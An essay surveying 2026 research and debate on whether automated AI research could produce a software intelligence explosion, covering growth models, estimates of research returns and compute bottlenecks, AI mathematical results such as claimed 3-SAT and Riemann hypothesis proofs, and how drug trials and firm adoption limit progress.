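With r at 1.5, the intervals shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, so A becomes infinite after 35 months, which could not happen in reality. The equation has no minimum time for an experiment or a training run, and no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in five minutes. It also assumes r is constant, although r must fall as software approaches the best that its chips allow, and it omits the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas.

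With r at 0.75, AI's improvements to itself still speed up progress. Each doubling of software efficiency would take 15 percent longer than the last, compared with 74 percent longer if research effort never grew. Progress would slow down, but software would still become a thousand times more efficient in under eight years. Such gradual progress would be very fast by the standards of most technologies.

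### Estimates of r from past research

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if effort doubles every year and A triples, r is about 1.6. Ho and Whitfill (2025) used this relationship to estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI. They measured effort by the number of papers published in each area and used earlier estimates of how fast the software had improved.

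The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean that progress accelerates after full automation. The 90 percent interval for language models was about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so r could easily be below 1 in those fields.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are poor. A count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. For output, they had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant pace. And no one had tested the equation on a workforce that grows many times larger within a few years, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

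Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew very quickly during the period the data cover. Some software improvements help mainly in very large models. If more computing power made part of the measured software progress possible, the historical r is too high for a period in which only software improves. But most estimates leave out gains made after a model's main training, and counting those would raise r.

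The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. Chan and colleagues' forecast that progress will become ten times as fast within a year and a half uses the averages from the three fields, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill themselves call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. If λ is 0.6 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years.

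Ho and Whitfill also tried a more direct measure of effort, using OpenAI's spending and staff numbers since 2022. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight because they estimated it made up about two-thirds of the research budget. Total effort on this measure grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency tripled each year, so r comes out just under 1. This measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, and including it would raise r.

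The adjustment that most weakens the case for an explosion is in the essay's appendix. The historical estimates come from a time when researchers and computing power both increased. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers would soar while the stock of chips stayed about the same. If research follows the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cotra used, and computing has two-thirds of the weight, extra labour alone is only a third as effective. Dividing every estimate of r by three lowers the range from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, so the feedback would slow down even after full automation.

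### Whether labour can replace compute

The Cobb-Douglas formula rests on an assumption about how well thinking can replace experiments. Researchers with few chips might design each experiment more carefully, test ideas on small models first, and drop bad ideas earlier. If this works well, scarce compute would barely slow an AI workforce. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large test, a million extra researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

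In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ (sigma). It measures how strongly a company shifts from labour to compute when labour becomes relatively more expensive. If σ is 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads the company to use 2 percent more compute per employee.

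If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that r alone determines the outcome. At exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas formula holds, and compute's share of the work reduces the effect of extra labour. Below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. Software progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as A rose. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible because, if they did, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

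They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. σ was 2.58 in the baseline version, where research uses labour and raw computing power. It was −0.10 in the other version, where researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

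Both answers explain why AI companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. In the baseline version, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of the budget rose. Companies would do this if computing could easily replace researchers' labor.

The other version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. If the price of computing halves while the largest models come to need ten times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. Whitfill and Wu found that the cost of near-frontier experiments had risen faster than wages. Companies still devoted a larger share of their spending to them, which suggests that companies could not do without these experiments.

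The statistics give some reason to prefer the second version. If raw computing power were what mattered, adding the size of the largest models should have made no difference, but it made an enormous one. The second version also depends more on the weakest data, however. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They didn't know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This implies that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second version's estimate could be badly wrong if it did.

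Later evidence makes the assumption look doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A different ratio would not change Whitfill and Wu's answer if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Progress could be fast even if σ is below 1, because the ceiling on its speed can be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a version of the formula in which σ is about 0.83. With today's chips and an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers, software progress would then be about 30 times as fast as it is today, or a year's worth every twelve days, which would allow an intelligence explosion. If labour and compute have equal weight and σ is 0.5,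 the ceiling is only twice today's speed, which would rule one out.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, and argues that this could let progress keep accelerating. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a fixed size, so neither labour nor experiments hold the other back. This doesn't work in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because the size of the experiments has to grow with that of the largest models.

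The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If researchers could predict reliably from tests a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. A one-time improvement would speed up research once, but wouldn't make it keep accelerating. For compute to stop being a bottleneck permanently, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small tests as the largest models grew.

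Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and seeing how much each discovers. The most important tests would need the largest models, which few organisations can afford to train.

### What a minimum cycle time changes

AI improves in steps, but the growth equation treats improvement as continuous, like interest that compounds at every instant. According to Ord's analysis, runaway growth lasts only as long as the steps keep getting shorter.

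Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs do the research that makes their own chips faster, and they take two years to double the chips' speed. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. But a new generation of chips can't arrive in a week, however fast the AIs think, and the runaway growth ends once the doubling time stops shrinking.

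The growth that remains could still be extremely fast. Suppose each pass through the loop improves AI by 10 percent, and automation shortens a pass from a year to a month. Growth rises from 10 percent a year to more than 200 percent a year and then stays there. Ord finds it plausible that AI would first improve at the pace of human research, then speed up as automation shortens the loop, then grow at a high but steady rate, and finally level off. It might level off because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data, possibly well below the limits of intelligence itself.

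Even without reaching infinity, AI could therefore still accelerate enough to pack many years of progress into a few. But removing the infinity weakens predictions of an unlimited explosion. If AI improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity. Ord concludes that nobody can tell from a limited period of data whether growth will run away.

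He also points out that most of these models describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because A measures efficiency. A company could run ever more copies of the same AI without any of them becoming more intelligent. Ord treats the models' results as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was a better use of their time. Ho and Whitfill are less sure in which direction the models are wrong. More intelligent researchers might achieve far more than extra copies would, but intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

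*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) addresses this gap by modelling efficiency and capability separately. It derives its conditions from how fast AI is taking over research tasks, which companies can already observe, whereas most earlier papers assume full automation and examine what would follow.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also start from the present. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stopped growing. They call such acceleration self-sustaining. This test is stricter than asking whether progress has sped up, because AI companies have kept adding staff and chips.

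The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1: the return to research, which plays the same role as r; how much a more capable model adds to research effort; and how much more capable models become when software improves. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which models gain about 4.5 points for each doubling of effective compute.

They use a return to research of 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Research effort then has to double every time A doubles. A doubling of A adds about 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by roughly 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would have sustained itself if switching to the newer model had made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

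Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure at about 9 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI had made research four times as productive over that range, as Anthropic's staff reported of Claude Mythos Preview, the gain would be about 9 percent a point. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop was probably even weaker.

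They present the calculation as very rough, and changing one input can reverse the result. Estimates of software progress for the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold figure is right and research inputs have tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below their estimate of the current gain. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total inputs have been growing fivefold a year and software efficiency has only tripled, the threshold is about 22 percent.

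The gain per point is also unlikely to stay the same. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when no model was much use in a laboratory. If the gain keeps growing, the loop could be too weak to sustain itself in 2026 and strong enough a year or two later. Cunningham and colleagues say their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

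Cunningham and colleagues also describe several ways in which an acceleration could begin and then stall. Suppose training involves two jobs that each cost $1 million, and AI becomes very good at improving just one of them. Making that job a hundred times cheaper reduces the total from $2 million to $1.01 million, and further work on it can save at most another $10,000. Some jobs also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs a chip already reaches half of the chip's maximum speed, no researcher can more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably be much better at some parts of the work than at others.

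New algorithms may also need more compute before they become useful. In an extreme version, an algorithmic improvement helps only as far as the available compute allows. AI researchers could then invent better methods for very large models but have to wait for new data centres before using them. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and others that past progress has tended to follow this pattern, with training methods improving about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

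This is among the best reasons to expect a software loop to go no faster than the supply of chips grows. But that supply has been growing quickly, and the computing used for the largest training runs has increased four- or fivefold a year since 2010. A loop limited by chips would keep AI improving at roughly its recent pace for as long as the supply kept growing like this. Progress would slow if that growth slowed. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and companies may eventually run out of money for larger ones.

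### The case that the loop will stay weak

Several sceptics accept that AI already helps to improve AI and doubt only that the gains will compound. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) writes that recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires that models be able to keep improving themselves, that each improvement lead to a bigger one, and that the process lose no efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that adding agents and compute brings more repetition and waste.

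The main example is the difference between improving one score and building a good model. Agents can already run experiments on their own to lower a model's average prediction error, but a model with a lower error is not necessarily more useful to its users. Lambert estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers get many separate ideas to work together, but tests of AI research skill mostly reward improving one number.

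This convincingly explains why agents can do well on such tests and still speed up a laboratory much less, but it is a weaker argument that progress can't accelerate. The growth equation already includes losses, since any λ below 1 means extra researchers waste some of their effort. In the example with r at 1.5, doubling the workforce makes progress only 50% faster, and progress still accelerates. Lambert would need to show that the losses are large enough to bring r below 1, but the essay doesn't estimate them.

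Lambert also expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. Whether it does depends on the scale used to measure it. On the Epoch index, a model gains about the same number of points for each doubling of effective compute, so exponential growth in A appears as a straight line.

Data could also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering bad text out of a training set helps a great deal the first time and much less after that. If past gains came largely from steps like this, a huge workforce of AI researchers might find few such steps left. But AI can also write new problems, check answers and build the simulated environments in which models are now trained. That kind of data could grow with the workforce, at least in subjects where a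 program can check the result.

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam makes the most quantitative version of the sceptical case. In September 2026, he estimated that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to become about five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He also argued that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources, that ideas are getting harder to find, and that there were no signs of progress accelerating. He still expects AI to progress very fast compared with almost any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

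Naam's estimate uses a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and all the co-authors belong. Their own figures imply that the loop would need to strengthen by a factor of less than two, well below Naam's estimate. The difference could come from the figure used for how much AI helps researchers. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If Cunningham and colleagues' calculation used the survey's figures, the loop would have to strengthen by a factor of about 3.5 to 7, close to Naam's range.

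Naam's result and an r of 1.2 to 1.9 could both be right, because they apply to different situations. Ho and Whitfill's estimates apply after full automation, when research effort grows in step with software. Naam's figure applies to the loop as it is now, when people still do essential parts of the work and each improvement in AI adds only a little to the total effort. If both are right, the loop is much too weak to accelerate today but would become strong enough when AI took over the remaining tasks.

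Naam means his argument to cover fully autonomous RSI as well, so he needs a reason why the loop would stay weak without people in it. His point about resources isn't enough on its own, because automation would itself provide exponentially more researchers. Scarce compute is a better reason. If extra labour is only a third as effective without extra chips, even an r of 1.9 is too low for progress to accelerate after full automation. The gradualists' best case therefore combines Naam's estimate of the present with Whitfill and Wu's second scenario, in which every important idea needs a large experiment.

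In November, five weeks after Naam's essay came out, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, a finding Salvaggio also cites. This undermines Naam's claim that there are no signs of acceleration, though the acceleration may not extend to the whole industry.

The finding weakens his estimate of the loop's strength much less. Anthropic was still adding people and chips while its progress sped up, so the acceleration may not have been self-sustaining. But it does suggest that the help from AI has grown since the surveys Cunningham and colleagues used. In October, Anthropic's staff said that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster, compared with 4 times for Mythos Preview in the spring. If both figures accurately measured research effort, and the newer model scored less than about eight points higher, the gain per point would have passed the 15 percent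 threshold. But both are loose self-reports, and a person's speed is only part of research effort, since experiments still need computing power. Companies could provide a better test by publishing how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, as Cunningham and colleagues ask.

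## How far progress depends on experiments and adoption outside the laboratory

Chollet argued that surroundings, rather than brains, usually limit what people achieve. If the same is true of AI, it should progress fastest where a computer can test ideas by itself, and slowest where testing needs laboratories, patients or customers. The results of 2026 mostly fit this pattern, although in mathematics the surroundings slowed AI very little.

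### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. An AI system that writes proofs in Lean can find its own mistakes and try again without waiting for a human expert.

The clearest case of AI working alone concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". The solver must determine whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. With 30 variables there are about a billion choices, and each extra variable doubles the number. Better methods avoid trying them all, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst cases would always take exponential time, meaning that adding some fixed number of variables would keep doubling the work, however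 large the puzzle. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis was wrong.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method for solving 3-SAT in less than exponential time. An internal Claude model found its core on 16 October with no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then helped improve the presentation. The model wrote 14 million tokens, which equals 28 days of a researcher's work by Chan and colleagues' rough estimate of 500,000 tokens per working day. A model at OpenAI independently found a similar result.

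People had only slightly more influence on a result from August. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on the distribution of the prime numbers. According to Anthropic, the model tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound related to it.

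The proof came three months later and involved much more human guidance. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting in an easier area of mathematics and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news reports in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The AI critic Gary Marcus argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone. The August attempt fits this view, though the two projects may have used different models.

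In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances. In 1946, Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place a given number of points on a flat surface (OpenAI, 2026). Four points at the corners of a square give four such pairs, while two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only very slightly faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements that exceed this limit. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck as saying that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. The surrounding culture seems to have held human mathematicians back.

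Companies may also be choosing problems that were easier than they looked. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that a reputation for difficulty can discourage people from working on a problem, and he expected AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the results, but a poor one for the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), pointed out that people had named its proof in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The proof also came much earlier than most people expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A group of skilled forecasters had put the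 chance of anyone solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year at 10 percent.

All these systems learned from centuries of human mathematics. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports a mathematician's comment that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Chollet was right that a mind needs such accumulated knowledge. But human mathematicians had the same published work, so this knowledge does not explain why the results came so quickly in 2026.

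Human institutions slow down what happens after a discovery. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, and independent checkers confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Understanding the proof will take far longer, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's October manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. But an AI system can build on a checked theorem at once, whether or not any person understands the proof.

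A discovery may also have no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's new method for 3-SAT simply tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number about 39,000 digits long. No computer could store such a puzzle, so the result made no real program faster, even though it overturned a central assumption of computer science.

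### From a protein design to an approved drug

Biologists usually have to make and test a design before they know whether it works. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Each protein was meant to bind, or attach, to a particular target molecule, as many drugs do. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026), a summary of a report in *Nature*.

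That rate is useful. If each design had an independent 11 percent chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 40 would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that bound. But the laboratory would still have to make and test the proteins, because the model's confidence in a design can't replace a measurement.

A protein that binds is also far from being a drug. It has to reach the right part of the body, leave other molecules alone, avoid provoking a harmful immune response and help patients. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) estimated how long each step typically takes in the pharmaceutical industry. The last column of the table is a judgement about where AI could save time.

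| Step | Typical time | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 1 year | Most of the search |
| Turning it into a candidate drug | 3.5 years | Much of the design, less of the laboratory testing |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1 year | Planning and analysis |
| Phase I trial, mainly for safety and dose | 1.5 years | Planning and paperwork |
| Phase II trial, for early evidence that the drug works | 2.5 years | Finding suitable patients |
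| Phase III trial, for firm evidence in a larger group | 2.5 years | Finding suitable patients |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 years | Preparing and reading documents |
| Total | 13.5 years | |

Even if AI made the first two steps instant, a new drug would still take nine years. Narayanan says clinical trials take 10 to 15 years, which is closer to the length of the whole process, but his main point holds because most of the time is spent on steps that a better design does not remove.

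AI could still greatly increase the number of new drugs. Paul and colleagues estimated that only about 12 percent of the drugs that enter phase I reach the market. The success rate is lowest in phase II, at 34 percent. If AI chose targets and molecules well enough to double that rate, companies would need to test about four drugs for each one approved, instead of eight or nine, though each drug would take as long as before.

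Society can also shorten the trials if it wants a result badly enough. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus, and American regulators authorised it in December. The design was quick partly because researchers had studied related viruses for years. Moderna also overlapped steps that normally run in sequence, and the US government paid for doses before anyone knew whether they would work.

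Even so, nearly all of those eleven months were spent on manufacturing and testing, so a faster designer could have saved two days at most. The main trial, described in *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* (Baden, El Sahly and colleagues, 2021), enrolled about 30,000 people, and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. Of the 196 people who did, 185 had received a placebo.

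A superhuman AI might eventually replace some trials with simulations of the human body. But before doctors could rely on such a simulation, someone would have to use patient data to show that it predicts what happens in real patients, including rare side effects. Much of human biology is still unknown, whereas the rules of mathematics are fully written down. Chan and colleagues also expect AI in biology to depend more on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive than feedback in mathematics or coding.

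Delays outside the laboratory are only partly reassuring, because they can slow benefits more than harms. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

Most jobs can use AI without a clinical trial, but firms still take time to change how they work. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it every day.

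The effects on profit and output are harder to see. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That increase is close to the average since the 1940s and at the low end of the range for the past two years. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

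A real but modest gain could go undetected in these statistics. If the 16 percent of employees who use AI every day became 10 percent more productive and nobody else changed, overall output per hour would rise by 1.6 percent. Spread over three years, that is about half a percentage point a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. A large gain across the whole economy would be much harder to miss.

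Electricity took longer to reach this stage. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, but by 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The share did not reach about half until around 1920. The comparison favors AI, because the Census figure counts any firm that uses AI at all, while David's measures the share of power that electric motors supplied. The share of factories with at least one electric motor or lamp would have been higher.

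Personal computers are a closer match, since individuals could buy one and start using it. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming found that nearly 40 percent of working-age American adults had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch. Computers had reached about 20 percent three years after IBM introduced its first PC in 1981. Productivity gains lagged well behind adoption. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up strongly until the mid-1990s.

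People have taken up AI faster than they took up electricity or computers, but firms have so far gained little that shows up in national figures. The history of computers would lead one to expect this four years after ChatGPT. The pattern supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that reorganising work takes longer than buying a tool. But it is weak evidence about how capable AI is, because electricity and computers were both already powerful during the years when productivity barely moved.

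### Whether a laboratory can run ahead of society

An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for other firms, and often without outside approval. In sixteen months, AI went from writing very little of Anthropic's approved code to writing most of it, whereas American factories took about two decades to go from getting less than 5 percent of their power from electricity to getting half. Code is only part of research, but this shows that a company can reorganise part of its work around AI very quickly.

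Slow adoption outside the laboratories could still hold them back by limiting their income. Chan and colleagues note that companies trying to automate AI research are already investing a larger share of US economic output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. If spending on computing hardware kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be almost sixteen times as large after three years. Investors may pay for some of that in the hope of later profits, but eventually the money has to come from customers.

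If spending stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, progress would slow but remain fast. Based on estimates from Genewein and colleagues, effective compute would rise about 4.5-fold a year instead of roughly tenfold, so growth that takes ten years at the current rate would take about fifteen. The slowdown could be worse, because researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

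Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of getting a given test score from an AI model has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, or even 13-fold. Cheaper AI should spread faster, but the company selling it earns less for each job. That company's income grows only if customers find many more uses for AI or keep paying for the newest models.

A shortage of money would slow a long intelligence explosion more than a short one. A company that already owned its chips could run an intense year of automated research on them, even if its customers were slow to adopt the results. Over ten years, it would need revenue to pay for new chips, power stations and data centres. Slow adoption is therefore a better argument against a long build-up of computing power than against a short burst of software progress. The burst would still depend on whether the existing chips could run enough experiments.

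Laboratories also need outside data for subjects in which a computer can't check the answers. To learn how to run a factory or treat a rare disease, models need records from people who do those things, or practice at doing them. Slow adoption reduces the supply of both. A company's systems could become superhuman at AI research without this data, but they might remain mediocre at work they had rarely seen.

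### Which abilities the outside world delays

How much experiments slow progress depends largely on how long each one takes. A program that takes a minute to test can be revised about half a million times in a year. A phase II trial that takes 2.5 years allows only four rounds in a decade if each builds on the results of the last. A company could run a thousand trials at once and learn much more in each round, but it would still get only four rounds.

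The outside world barely delays superhuman ability in mathematics, algorithm design, much of programming, and finding security flaws in software that a system can run and attack for itself. In AI research, agents can test small changes quickly, but a test on one of the largest models may take months and a great many chips. Designing better chips or robots takes longer still, because factories have to build them. The longest delays affect skills such as curing chronic diseases or running a government well, where results take years to appear and other people have to agree to the experiment.

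Many of these skills overlap, and general reasoning might carry over from subjects with quick tests to subjects with slow ones. A system that reasoned much better than any doctor might learn more from each trial and from existing medical records. GPT-6 designed proteins without being a specialised biology model, which is some evidence that reasoning carries over. But AI agents that were already good engineers showed weak judgement on open research questions, which suggests that it doesn't. Williams thinks AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

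Superintelligence requires greatly superhuman performance in nearly all domains, so its date depends heavily on how well ability in one domain carries over to others. If it carries over poorly, AI might become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which Chan and colleagues think would give society more time to respond. Superintelligence could arrive before most firms have reorganised around today's models if ability carries over well. Patients would still have to wait for its medicines, because regulators need evidence that a drug is safe even if the AI that designed it is right about its safety.
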